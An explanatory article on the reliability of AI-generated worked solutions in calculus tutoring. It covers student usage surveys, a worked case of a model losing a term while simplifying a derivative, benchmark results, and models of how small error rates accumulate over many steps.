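# Reliability of AI-generated worked solutions in mathematics tutoring

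## How students get worked solutions from AI

A worked solution shows every step from a mathematics problem to its answer, for a student to study or copy. For a long time, students got these solutions from teachers, tutors and textbooks, and someone had usually checked them. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, students have also been able to get them within seconds from a language model, an AI system that generates text. The strongest models of late 2026 rarely get a routine calculus exercise wrong. But students use many models in many settings, and a solution that applies the right rule but contains an algebra mistake looks much like a correct one.

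### Three routes to the student

Most students who use AI go directly to a general chatbot. They type in or photograph the problem, and the chatbot writes out a solution. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2026. It found that 70% used AI for schoolwork, and 68% of those users turned to multi-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok. No teacher or editor sees the chatbot's solution before the student does. The next student to ask may get a different solution, so nobody can keep a list of known mistakes as a publisher does for a textbook.

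The AI summaries above search results work in much the same way, and students can come across them without looking for AI. When asked what they do first when stuck, 12% of the teenagers chose a web search with such a summary available and 10% chose an AI tool. School filters only partly block access to AI tools. Among the teenagers who used AI for schoolwork, 44% had found a tool blocked on a school network or device, and 59% of that group had switched to their own phone or laptop.

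A chatbot's tutoring mode gives students questions and hints instead of a finished solution. OpenAI added one to ChatGPT, called study mode, in July 2025. Anthropic had introduced a similar Learning Mode for its chatbot Claude that April, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's Study Mode will guide students to an answer*. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) explains that the mode ran on custom system instructions, which are text the company places before the student's messages. The underlying model was the ordinary one, so although students received solutions a piece at a time, there is little reason to think the algebra was more accurate. OpenAI accepted "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations" so that it could revise the instructions quickly. Students could switch the mode off in the middle of a chat.

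OpenAI's help page *Using study mode in ChatGPT* now lists the mode as available on every plan and with every ChatGPT model, so a teacher cannot judge how reliable the mathematics is just from knowing that a student used study mode. Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* describes a small test in which the reviewer deliberately wrote 0.000084 as 8.4 × 10⁻⁷ (the exponent should be −5), and ChatGPT flagged the mistake and went through the conversion step by step. One planted error on an easy topic is weak evidence of how the mode handles anything harder.

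The remaining way students get worked solutions is from an intelligent tutoring system, software that follows a student's steps and gives hints. Traditionally, people write and check the hints in advance, and the software compares each of the student's steps with a built-in expert model of the problem. Gupta, Reddig and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Final Answers* that developers build such systems to be 100% accurate. In some newer products, a language model writes the hints as the student works. The best-known example is Khanmigo, from the education non-profit Khan Academy. In the Common Sense Media survey, 14% of the AI users had used a tutor of this kind.

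In some designs, fixed rules supply the correct solution and the model only words the hint, while in others the model also works out the mathematics, and this difference matters for errors. Gupta and colleagues favour limiting the model to writing questions and hints. They argue that a language model used alone as a tutor is a step backwards from the older systems because it is less accurate and does not keep track of what the student knows. They based the claim about accuracy on OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, all well behind those of 2026. The claim about tracking what the student knows depends less on the age of the model.

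### How many students use AI for mathematics

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54% had used a chatbot for help with schoolwork, and one in ten did all or most of their schoolwork that way. Education Week (2026) reports that 43% of those surveyed had used AI to solve math problems. Because a chatbot can give an answer without showing the working, the share of teenagers who read worked solutions is presumably somewhat lower.

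Student use of AI for homework grew quickly during 2025. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) reports survey results from the American Youth Panel, which is run by the research organisation RAND and covers middle school, high school and college students. The share using AI for homework rose from 48% in May to 62% in December, according to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026). Both figures come from the same panel, so they are better evidence of growth than a comparison of Pew's 54% with Common Sense Media's 70%, which are based on different questions.

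*In a new survey, AI scores high as a math learning tool* (eSchool News, 2026) reported that 68% of entrants to the 2026 MathWorks Math Modeling Challenge, an American contest, used AI for math assignments or exams. Most did so only occasionally, while 20% did so weekly and 10% daily. Nearly half said it helped them understand a topic without having to find a tutor, and a third used it to check answers before handing work in. Contest entrants are not typical students, though, and might be expected to need less help than most.

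Figures from outside the United States are broader and less specific to mathematics. PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds in dozens of countries, included questions about chatbots for the first time in 2025. *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that 46% of students in OECD countries use them at least weekly "to help them learn". According to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, on average 14% of students never or almost never used AI for any of the school purposes on the questionnaire, and about one in five used it almost daily. The questionnaire listed summarising texts, preliminary research, drafting written work and general help with learning, but had no separate item for mathematics. OpenAI reports in *New ways to learn math and science in ChatGPT* (2026) that 140 million people a week use ChatGPT to understand mathematics and science concepts, but this total combines the two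 subjects and is not limited to students.

Surveys depend on what students are willing to admit, so measures of behaviour are also useful. Sina Rismanchian of the University of California, Irvine, and researchers at the publisher McGraw Hill examined millions of student interactions with ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, before and after ChatGPT's release. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graphing problems, which a student would have to photograph and then redraw by hand. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports that by late 2025, average time on a word problem had fallen by 31% among high school students and 27% among college students, from about four minutes to under three. Time on graphing problems stayed about the same. The drop for word problems was 9% in middle school and close to zero among fifth graders.

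College placement tests showed the same pattern when students took them unsupervised, but time on word problems returned to normal when a proctor was present. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers could not see what else was on the students' screens, but it is hard to think of another cause that would fit all of it.

### How a language model writes a solution

A language model works with tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or symbols. It computes a probability for each token that could come next, based on the text so far. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the solution is complete. A computer algebra system such as SymPy or Mathematica expands brackets by fixed, exact rules. A language model working alone has no such rules and instead produces a continuation that its training has made probable. When a strong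 model works on a routine exercise, that continuation is nearly always correct. Because each new token depends on the earlier ones, a wrong sign in one line tends to carry over into the next.

Many current models also "reason" before they answer. The model first writes a working draft, sometimes very long, by the same token-by-token process, and then writes the solution for the student. Developers train this behaviour largely on problems whose answers a program can check, rewarding drafts that lead to the correct answer. In the draft, the model can take smaller steps, try a second method and go back after a contradiction. The student usually sees only a summary of the draft, or none of it, and the steps in the solution may differ from those the model used to reach the answer. Long drafts take time and money, so a quick or free setting may use less of this reasoning than the setting used for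 a published test score.

### The two stages of a differentiation exercise

Much of first-year calculus consists of finding derivatives. The derivative of a function gives its rate of change at each point, or equivalently the slope of its graph there. The derivative of x², for example, is 2x, so at x = 3 the graph of x² climbs at a rate of 6. Students learn the derivatives of a few basic functions and then some rules for combining them:

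- The product rule covers two functions multiplied together: take the derivative of the first times the second, and add the first times the derivative of the second.
- The quotient rule covers one function divided by another: take the derivative of the top times the bottom, subtract the top times the derivative of the bottom, and divide the result by the square of the bottom.
- The chain rule covers a function inside another function: take the derivative of the outer one, leaving the inner one in place, and multiply by the derivative of the inner one.

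Take f(x) = (x² + 1)(x − 3). The derivative of x² + 1 is 2x and the derivative of x − 3 is 1, so the product rule gives

f′(x) = 2x(x − 3) + (x² + 1).

At this point the calculus is over, and the line above is already a correct answer. What usually follows is simplification, which means rewriting an expression in a shorter or more standard form without changing its value. Multiplying out the first bracket gives 2x² − 6x + x² + 1, and collecting the like terms gives

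f′(x) = 3x² − 6x + 1.

Differentiation is the new material of the course, while simplification is algebra from earlier years, which a textbook solution often covers in a single line. Students still need to simplify because a typical next question is where the graph of f is level. To answer it, they set the derivative equal to zero, which gives the ordinary quadratic equation 3x² − 6x + 1 = 0 if they have simplified and an awkward equation otherwise.

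The unsimplified and simplified derivatives are equivalent expressions, meaning they have the same value wherever both are defined. At x = 2, for instance, both equal 1. Both derivatives are defined for every number x, but expressions with fractions, roots or logarithms require attention to the domain, the set of inputs for which an expression has a value. The fraction (x² − 9)/(x − 3) simplifies to x + 3, and the two agree everywhere except at x = 3, where x + 3 equals 6 but the fraction is undefined because its denominator is zero. They count as equivalent, though a careful solution adds the note "for x ≠ 3".

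Equivalent expressions can look different, and automatic graders can confuse equivalence with appearance. When Gupta and colleagues had GPT-4 compare models' answers with those of an algebra tutor, it sometimes marked √4 wrong because the tutor's answer was 2, and human reviewers had to correct the verdict. A simplification error, by contrast, is a step that is meant to rewrite an expression but changes its value. A language model can apply the product rule correctly and still make a simplification error in the next line.

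### Why an error in the steps matters

Studying worked solutions can help beginners learn mathematics. In 1985 the psychologists John Sweller and Graham Cooper published a series of algebra experiments in which some students studied worked examples while others solved the same kind of problem unaided. The students who studied examples got through the material faster and later solved similar problems more quickly and with fewer mistakes, but they had no advantage on problems with a different structure. Educational psychologists call this the worked-example effect. The usual explanation is that searching for a solution takes up most of a beginner's working memory, leaving little for noticing the solution's pattern. The effect weakens as prior knowledge grows, and it can reverse for advanced students.

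The students who gain most from a worked solution are also the least able to judge it. Suppose an answer key misprints 3x² − 6x + 1 as 3x² + 6x + 1. A student who has done the exercise notices the mismatch, rechecks the work, and probably loses ten minutes. In a worked solution, a line of algebra seems to justify the same wrong sign, and a beginner may come away believing that 2x times −3 is +6x. Gupta and colleagues have this worry about AI tutors in general: plausible mistakes may leave students with misconceptions that interfere with later learning. The worry applies to unmarked errors, since teachers sometimes deliberately show examples labelled as wrong, and students can learn from those.

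A student's exposure to AI errors depends on how the student uses the solution. Among the teenagers in Common Sense Media's survey who used AI for schoolwork, 43% used it to check an answer they had already worked out. A student whose answer was right may still defer to the chatbot when it is wrong. Another 35% took an answer from AI and then fixed or improved it using what they knew, and 25% used one exactly as it came. Respondents could choose more than one reply, so these groups overlap.

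## How a correct derivative is followed by a wrong simplification

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, once differentiated a function correctly but then lost a t² while adding two fractions. This was the first error in its working, and it came near the end. *Motivation for Benchmarking LLMs With the Derivative*, an unsigned web page from December 2025 or earlier, shows the full working.

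### A t² goes missing

The function was

f(t) = (1 + 16t²)/(4t)³.

Claude began by rewriting it, which was a good choice because it avoids the quotient rule altogether. The denominator (4t)³ equals 64t³, and dividing each term of the numerator by 64t³ gives

f(t) = 1/(64t³) + 16t²/(64t³) = 1/(64t³) + 1/(4t).

Claude then used the power rule, under which the derivative of tⁿ is n times tⁿ⁻¹. The rule also covers negative powers, so 1/t³, which is t⁻³, becomes −3t⁻⁴. The result was

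f′(t) = −3/(64t⁴) − 1/(4t²).

This is a complete and correct answer. But Claude went on, "to express in standard form", and looked for a common denominator so that it could merge the two fractions. It settled on 64t⁴, which does work, and wrote

−3/(64t⁴) − 16/(64t⁴) = −19/(64t⁴).

The mistake is the fraction 16/(64t⁴), which is supposed to equal 1/(4t²). Turning 4t² into 64t⁴ takes a multiplication by 16t², and the top of the fraction needs the same multiplication, so 1/(4t²) is really 16t²/(64t⁴). Claude supplied the 16 and left out the t². With the t² restored, the derivative is

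f′(t) = −(3 + 16t²)/(64t⁴).

A few lines earlier, the model had correctly simplified 16t²/(64t³) to 1/(4t). The later error involved the same kind of operation in the opposite direction, so it is hard to attribute to a general inability to apply the rule.

The wrong answer looks more simplified than the correct one, so a student who judged by appearance would choose it. It is a single number over a power of t, which is how textbook exercises often end. The correct numerator, 3 + 16t², cannot be shortened because 3 and 16t² are not like terms. Dropping the t² left 3 and 16, which could be added to give a single number.

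The wrong formula would also give correct results in some ordinary uses. Both versions are negative for every t other than zero, so a student using the wrong one to find where the function is falling would still reach the right conclusion. The two are equal at t = 1, where t² is 1, so substituting 1 would not reveal the error. At t = 10, however, the true slope is about 84 times as steep as the one the wrong formula gives.

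Claude correctly differentiated another function from the same page, (1 + √x)³, by expanding the bracket first. It stopped sooner this time, leaving the answer as three separate terms, 3/(2√x) + 3 + 3√x/2. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used the chain rule and gave 3(1 + √x)²/(2√x), which is equivalent.

### The benchmark behind the example

The benchmark was built to compare how well models follow strict symbolic rules without a slip. A program generated random expressions, so the models were unlikely to have memorised the answers. The expressions ranged from 5t²/2 + 6t to products of five factors with logarithms and exponentials inside. Every model received the same instructions, including one to show its reasoning. The computer algebra system SymPy supplied the correct derivatives, and answers in an equivalent form counted as correct. For Claude's function, SymPy gave (−16t² − 3)/(64t⁴), which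 is the correct merger above.

The author had expected models to drop symbols all the time, but the best ones seldom did. The benchmark was "saturated" after about 60 expressions, meaning that the top models got nearly everything right and it could no longer separate them. The author was paying for the tests personally and could not afford to continue with harder expressions. Sonnet 4.5 was not among the top models and did badly compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model running in its "thinking" mode. The author suspected that telling Sonnet 4.5 to think harder would have helped.

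The scores don't reliably show how common simplification errors are. Only the last line of each solution counted toward the mark, on the assumption that a right answer meant right steps. An answer also counted as wrong if the software could not read its formatting. The author allowed no second attempts, tested weak models fewer times than strong ones and left out the expensive models. The Sonnet 4.5 case therefore shows that a capable model of late 2025 could make this error on a short exercise, but not how often it did.

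### Five chatbots and thirteen types of problem

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Calculus Problem-Solving* (Moon, March 2025) looked at the same pattern on a larger scale, testing ChatGPT 4o, Copilot Pro, Gemini Advanced, Claude Pro and Meta AI. Newer models have since replaced the ones behind all five products. Copilot Pro, Gemini Advanced and Claude Pro were subscription names, not model names, so it is uncertain which models Moon tested in those cases.

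Moon gave all five chatbots the same problem from each of 13 types. For each of ten types, every chatbot then wrote 20 more problems, and all five attempted all 100, giving 500 marked answers per type. The other three types need functions with convenient turning points or inflection points. The chatbots often failed to construct these, so those sets are much smaller.

| Problem type | Correct answers | Did the prompt for Moon's own problem ask for simplifying or factoring? |
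|---|---|---|
| Derivative from the limit definition | 500/500 | No |
| Chain rule | 500/500 | No |
| Power rule | 474/500 | Yes |
| Tangent to a curve given by an equation in x and y | 459/500 | No |
| Chain rule with quotient rule | 401/500 | Yes |
| Product rule | 395/500 | Yes |
| Quotient rule | 371/500 | Only in a retry |
| Word problem (cheapest enclosure) | 294/500 | No |
| Tangent to the graph of a function | 293/500 | No |
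| Where a function increases or decreases | 245/500 | No |
| Highest and lowest values on an interval | 109/125 | No |
| Peaks and troughs by the second derivative | 76/90 | No |
| Inflection points | 77/80 | No |

ChatGPT 4o scored highest, with 94.7% of its answers correct, and Meta AI lowest, with 56.8%. Moon attributes the scores in the middle of the table to chatbots having learned the differentiation rules but often making mistakes in the algebra that followed.

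The product-rule problem supports this most directly. The function was (x² − 2x + 3)(3x² + 3x − 2), and the rule gives

(2x − 2)(3x² + 3x − 2) + (x² − 2x + 3)(6x + 3).

Multiplying out takes twelve small products, and collecting them gives 12x³ − 9x² + 2x + 13. According to Moon, all five chatbots applied the product rule correctly, but only ChatGPT 4o simplified the result correctly. The prompt may have made mistakes more likely, because it asked for a factored answer and this cubic has no factor with rational coefficients. Moon does not print the four wrong answers, so it is unclear whether the mistakes came from expanding the brackets or from trying to factor.

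On the quotient-rule problem the trouble took several forms. The function was

f(x) = (−x² − 3x + 4)/(x² − 1),

and the quotient rule leads to (3x² − 6x + 3)/(x² − 1)². The numerator is 3(x − 1)² and the denominator is (x − 1)²(x + 1)², so the common factor (x − 1)² cancels and leaves 3/(x + 1)², for x ≠ 1. Copilot Pro and Claude Pro gave the short form at once. ChatGPT 4o first gave the long form, which is also correct, and Moon then asked it to factor and simplify.

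Gemini Advanced kept returning −(x + 4)/(x + 1) no matter how Moon reworded the request. This is a correct simplification of the original function, but it is not the derivative. The numerator of f is −(x + 4)(x − 1) and the denominator is (x + 1)(x − 1), so x − 1 cancels. Applying the quotient rule once to the simplified function would have given 3/(x + 1)².

Meta AI applied the quotient rule correctly but then expanded (x² − 1)(−2x − 3) incorrectly. The last of the four products is (−1)(−3) = 3, but Meta AI kept writing 3x or 3x². Moon told it the correct product and asked again, without success. With 3x in place of 3, the numerator comes to 3x² − 3x instead of 3x² − 6x + 3, so it is no longer a multiple of (x − 1)² and only one factor of x − 1 cancels. Neither error leads to Meta AI's final answer, 1/(x − 1), so it must have made at least one more mistake.

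For the combination of chain and quotient rules, Moon used the fifth power of a fraction:

f(x) = ((−6x + 5)/(2x² − 3))⁵.

The derivative of the fraction inside is (12x² − 20x + 18)/(2x² − 3)². The chain rule multiplies it by five times the fourth power of the fraction, which gives

5(−6x + 5)⁴(12x² − 20x + 18)/(2x² − 3)⁶.

This derivative is correct. The usual next step is to take a 2 out of the bracket, which turns the 5 in front into 10 and the bracket into 6x² − 10x + 9. ChatGPT 4o changed the 5 to 10 but left 12x² − 20x + 18 in the bracket, so its answer was twice the correct derivative. Only Claude Pro solved the problem, and only after a second prompt told it to use the chain rule with the quotient rule. Yet ChatGPT 4o and Claude Pro each got 99 right out of 100 problems of this type that the chatbots wrote. Moon's problem was evidently harder than most of those.

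The power-rule problem shows how the choice of method affects the amount of algebra. Moon asked for the derivative of (−9x⁷ − 8x⁴ + 4x²)/(−6x⁵). Dividing first leaves three simple powers, as in the Sonnet 4.5 case. Claude Pro instead used the quotient rule, which is valid but produces 108x¹¹ − 48x⁸ + 72x⁶ over 36x¹⁰ before anything cancels. Claude Pro's final answer had the right powers of x but the wrong coefficients. Meta AI also got the problem wrong at first, but succeeded after Moon broke the calculation into small steps.

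### Was the algebra really to blame?

Some of Moon's figures fit the explanation well. Together, the five chatbots were correct in 95 of 100 attempts at quotient rule problems written by Gemini Advanced, but in only 55 of 100 attempts at those written by ChatGPT 4o. Both sets use the same rule, so the difference presumably comes from the expressions. Moon describes ChatGPT's problems as algebraically demanding.

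The perfect score on the chain rule is weaker evidence than it looks because Moon's prompt asked only for the derivative of (3x − 2x²)³, and 3(3x − 2x²)²(3 − 4x) is a full answer. If the prompt had asked for an expanded result, the chatbots would have had to reach 81x² − 216x³ + 180x⁴ − 48x⁵, with many chances for error. Comparing the chain rule with the product rule therefore partly compares unsimplified answers with answers that were simplified further.

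The limit definition is a fairer test because it requires some algebra. It gives the derivative by calculating the slope between two points on the graph and letting the points come together. For a quadratic, the algebra is short and standard, expanding (x + h)² and cancelling an h, and the chatbots got 500 out of 500. They seem to have had difficulty with longer expressions, where there are more terms to keep track of.

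Algebra mistakes cannot explain all the errors either. The lowest scores in the table are on problems that use the derivative to find something else, such as where a function increases. Moon attributes the errors on word problems mainly to setting up the wrong function before differentiating.

Moon's method is also a reason for caution. The stated procedure was to record only the first valid attempt, but the comments on individual problems describe rewritten prompts, hints and repeated tries, and the chatbots did not all receive the same help. On one tangent problem, ChatGPT 4o gave a wrong answer, was told "It's wrong," and then got it right. One person marked more than 5,000 answers, apparently with no second marker.

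Recalculation confirms twelve of Moon's own 13 answers. The answer to the power-rule problem should be 3x − 4/(3x²) + 2/x⁴, but the paper gives the last term as 2/x². This is probably a misprint, since Moon marked three chatbots correct on that problem. The grading of the combined chain and quotient problem is more worrying. Moon marks ChatGPT 4o's answer, which counts the factor 2 twice, as wrong, but describes what seems to be the identical expression from Copilot Pro as correct up to that point. The expression is wrong in both places according to Moon's own answer key.

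The totals are also inconsistent. The scores for the 13 types add up to 4,194 correct answers out of 5,295 (79%), but Moon reports 4,259 (80%). This difference is small, but the breakdown of errors affects the main claim. Moon attributes to algebra 62% of errors for Meta AI, 41% for Copilot Pro, 23% for Gemini Advanced, 18% for Claude Pro and 12% for ChatGPT 4o, and concludes that algebra accounts for the majority of mistakes. Weighting those shares by the number of errors each chatbot made gives about 42%, which is not a majority. Algebra would still be the largest category overall, but for ChatGPT 4o and Claude Pro it comes slightly behind conceptual errors. The categories may also overlap, since Meta AI's three shares add up to 121%.

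In early 2025, widely used chatbots could apply a differentiation rule correctly and then fail at the algebra, and the weaker products did so often, but the percentages should not be carried over to current models. *ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2025) assembled 35,368 symbolic problems by making small changes to a set of originals, such as replacing numbers with letters. Most models performed far worse on the changed problems, though the top systems were already much more robust.

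### The kinds of simplification error

Classifying a wrong solution requires deciding which wrong line counts as the error. In *LinAlg-Bench*, Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq (2026) classified 1,156 wrong answers from ten models by the earliest wrong step. Their problems were matrix calculations, but the same rule works for calculus because the lines after an error are often correct work on a wrong expression. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, adding 3 and 16 to get 19 was correct arithmetic, and the error was in the line before.

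A **lost sign** is an error in which a term has the right size but the wrong sign. It happens easily when a minus stands in front of a bracket, as in integration by parts, a method for reversing differentiation that introduces a new minus each time it is used. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) gives an example in which −2(xeˣ − eˣ) should become −2xeˣ + 2eˣ but is written as −2xeˣ − 2eˣ.

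In one case from that paper, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B was computing a determinant, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. It wrote a minus sign where a plus sign belonged, did everything else correctly, and got 323 instead of 83.

In integration by parts, the sign most often flipped in a step for which the model showed no working, so a student would see only that the sign had changed between two lines. That study tested five open models from 2024 and early 2025. In *LinAlg-Bench*, where models had to work without code or other tools, sign errors made up 270 of the 1,156 failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and two older open models produced 221 of these sign errors, and Gemini 3 Pro produced none.

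Some simplifications **lose a power** of the variable, as with the missing t² in the Sonnet 4.5 case. The 2/x² in Moon's answer key, if it is more than a misprint, is a human example of the same error. Neither error shows up when the variable equals 1.

ChatGPT 4o doubled the derivative by counting a factor twice. This kind of error changes every nonzero slope but not the zeros or signs of the derivative. A student could therefore use the doubled formula to find where the graph is level and still get the correct answer, x = 5/6.

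**Illegal cancelling.** A number or expression can cancel between the top and bottom of a fraction only if it multiplies the whole of each. Students often overlook this. *Sharing a unit, measuring a length* (2026), an analysis of how schools teach fractions, lists the pupil who reads (x + 2)/2 as x. It cites earlier research that links the error to the look of the notation and to teaching that never spells out the difference between terms, which are added, and factors, which are multiplied. The quotient rule offers a similar temptation. In Moon's problem the numerator starts out as

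(−2x − 3)(x² − 1) − 2x(−x² − 3x + 4),

and x² − 1 also appears in the denominator. Cancelling it against the first product alone would be illegal, because the second product does not contain it. Neither Moon's comments nor the workings printed with the derivative benchmark include a clear case of a chatbot doing this, so for now it is better documented as a student error than as an AI error.

**Wrong expansion.** Meta AI's failure to multiply out (x² − 1)(−2x − 3) is one example. Dakshit and Sinha Roy (2025), in *Interpretability Framework for LLMs in Undergraduate Calculus*, gave real university exams to Gemma 3, a small open model from Google. It sometimes made the related mistake of turning √(x + 2) into √x + 2. At x = 2, the first expression equals 2 and the second about 3.4. The model was writing in plain text, so it may only have dropped the brackets, but a student copying the line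 would be wrong either way. Gemma 3 scored slightly above the class average on all three final exams, although the one expert who marked its work also found mistakes in adding and subtracting whole numbers. The researchers thought students were generally more careful than the model with roots, fractions and logarithms.

Still, the overlap with student errors is large. *Common Math Errors* (2025), a calculus teacher's list for first-year students, has five sections, and only the last covers calculus. The teacher writes that nearly all the errors in the other four also turn up in calculus class.

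Some wrong derivatives fall outside these kinds because the error is in the calculus itself. When GPT-4 was new, Andrew Roberts and Susan Bonham of Langara College in Canada gave the older GPT-3.5 a problem about the volume of a container. The model differentiated one term of the volume formula with respect to R and the next with respect to h. Roberts and Bonham considered the result's plausibility the main danger for a student. In 2025, Gemma 3 still got most problems on partial derivatives wrong because of errors in the chain rule.

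## Why language models make algebra errors

Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped the t² after differentiating, and four of the five chatbots Moon tested applied the product rule correctly but failed to simplify the result. The two steps look similar on the page, but they require different things of a system that writes one token at a time.

### Why simplification is the harder task

Differentiation rules are local, in that the form of the function determines which rule applies and the rule determines the layout of the answer. With the product rule, for instance, much of the new line is copied from the old one, with a few pieces replaced.

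The best simplified form of an expression depends on its use. A student who wants to cancel a factor needs 3(x − 1)², while one who wants to add another polynomial needs 3x² − 6x + 3. Exact software also has trouble choosing a useful form. One problem that Shalyt and colleagues used in their ASyMOB benchmark has the answer √x/2, but Mathematica returned e to the power (log x − 2 log 2)/2, an equivalent expression that few students would recognise. *Learning to Unscramble* (2026), which covers a neural network built only to simplify, measures success by comparing the result either with the starting expression or with a known short form. By the second standard, the network failed on only 63 of 9,934 expressions in one test set, so a neural network can learn to simplify.

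Simplifying an expression also requires keeping track of many terms exactly. Multiplying out the derivative in Moon's product-rule problem involves twelve small products. The model has to get the sign, coefficient and power of x right in each one, then collect matching powers from different places in a long line. A single mistake usually changes the value of the whole expression.

Unlike a computer algebra system, a language model has no fixed rules guaranteeing that each new line equals the one before it. It writes probable continuations, and a line with a missing t² can be quite probable. The model can test a step by substituting a number into both lines, but only if it writes the test out and gets the arithmetic right.

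*Sketchpad* (2026) separates planning and copying errors from algebra errors by having a small model pass each algebra step to a certified procedure. The answer can then be wrong only if the plan is wrong, the model copies something incorrectly, or a procedure has a fault. A model that does its own algebra can make the same planning and copying errors and can also get the algebra itself wrong.

### How small error rates add up

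Suppose a solution has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and it never corrects a mistake. The probability that the whole solution is right is pⁿ. If p is 99%, a twelve-step solution is right with probability 0.99¹² ≈ 0.89, so about one solution in nine contains an error. If p is 99.9%, the probability rises to 0.999¹² ≈ 0.99.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearranged the formula to find how many steps a model can take before its chance of making no errors drops to some level s. The number is ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the model's accuracy on each step. For an even chance, that gives about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and about 693 at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point, hardly visible on a short test, lets the model write solutions ten times as long with the same chance of getting every step right.

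The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of completing fifteen turns without an error.

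The models' accuracy on each step fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation history to contain more or fewer wrong totals. Models made more new errors at turn 100 when the history contained more errors, and this was true even of models with more than 200 billion parameters. The researchers suggest that a model trained to continue a text plausibly will continue an error-filled text with more errors. In a worked solution, this would make a second mistake more likely after the first.

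Steps also differ in difficulty. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write just the answer. Many errors came at "close carries", the roughly one-fifth of columns that add up to 9 or 10, where being off by one changes whether to carry. Errors on these columns looked largely independent, and the pⁿ formula often described them well when n counted only the close carries. In algebra, n might be the number of risky steps, such as removing a bracket after a minus sign, with most other lines adding little risk.

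Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that the formula did not fit their data. They ran about 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, with reasoning switched on. They attribute the errors to attention, the mechanism by which a model weights earlier tokens when it computes the next one. In their account, each irrelevant token gets slightly too much weight, these small errors add up over a long text, and the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold.

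Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and a count q of the directions in which an error can plausibly go. When q is 2, the accuracy on a task of length c is

1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

The difference matters in practice for short tasks. If a model gets half of all 100-step tasks right, pⁿ predicts that it will get 71% of 50-step tasks and 92% of 12-step tasks right. This formula with q = 2 predicts 94% and practically 100%. If algebra behaves like these tasks, errors in routine exercises are rarer than pⁿ suggests, but they become common fairly suddenly as expressions get longer. The formula fitted most of the tasks closely but failed completely for ordinary addition with Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths.

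### How rereading changes the calculation

The formula pⁿ also assumes that a mistake is never corrected. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) instead treats a solution as moving between a good state and a bad one, where each step may break a good solution or repair a bad one. If the chance of repair is zero, this reduces to pⁿ. But if each step has a 1% chance of breaking a good solution and a 50% chance of repairing a bad one, accuracy levels off at about 98%, while pⁿ falls to 37% after 100 steps.

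Models that reason before answering seem to gain something like this. In the running-total task, Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected by wrong totals in the history. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could add no more than six, while its reasoning version, R1, could add over 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Under the pⁿ model, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps, and a twelve-step solution would be right 99.9% of the time. That figure is optimistic for algebra, because adding two-digit numbers is easier than expanding brackets, but it helps explain why strong models rarely fail on routine calculus.

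It is less certain how much of the gain comes from catching mistakes. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that once a reasoning model had reached a candidate answer, further checking rarely changed it. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that a wrong first step usually led to a wrong final answer. Neither result rules out small corrections before the first answer. Smaller, more explicit steps would also raise accuracy even if the model never corrected anything.

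Locating an error is easier for a model than deciding unprompted to look for one. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, often identified the earliest wrong step when researchers planted a single error in arithmetic and equation-solving steps and asked the model to find it. Being told about an error doesn't ensure that a model fixes it. In *FoE* (2026), researchers told reasoning models that they had made an early mistake. Within a model's first solution attempt, 67.1% of the responses were true corrections and 32.4% were fake ones. In later attempts at the same problem, fake corrections and refusals outnumbered true corrections. For a student, "let me double-check" in a solution is therefore only modest evidence that the algebra is right.

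### Familiar problems in unfamiliar forms

ASyMOB tests how language models perform when a problem requires more algebra but the same method. Shalyt and colleagues started with 100 university-level seed problems, 55 from existing collections and competitions and 45 of their own. The problems covered integrals, differential equations, series, limits and hypergeometric functions (a family of functions defined by infinite series). The researchers then created variants by adding letters, numbers or needlessly complicated expressions, which brought the total to 35,368 problems, including the seeds.

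For example, changing ∫x²eˣ dx to ∫x²e^(Fx) dx adds a letter that the model must carry through every line, but integration by parts still solves the problem. Other variants contained an expression that always equals 1, such as sin²(−Qx) + cos²(Qx), so the final answer stayed the same. Each model had one attempt per problem, and software compared its final answer with the correct one by symbolic simplification and by substituting random numbers.

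Across 18 combinations of model and setting, average final-answer accuracy fell from 74.6% on the seeds to 46.8% on the full benchmark. The table shows some of the scores, in percent. In every column except the last, the models worked without code.

| Model | Seeds | Letters added | Expressions equal to 1 added | Full benchmark | Full benchmark, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 75.9 | 84.7 | 78.5 | 69.5 |
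| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 78.8 | 80.1 | 78.3 | – |
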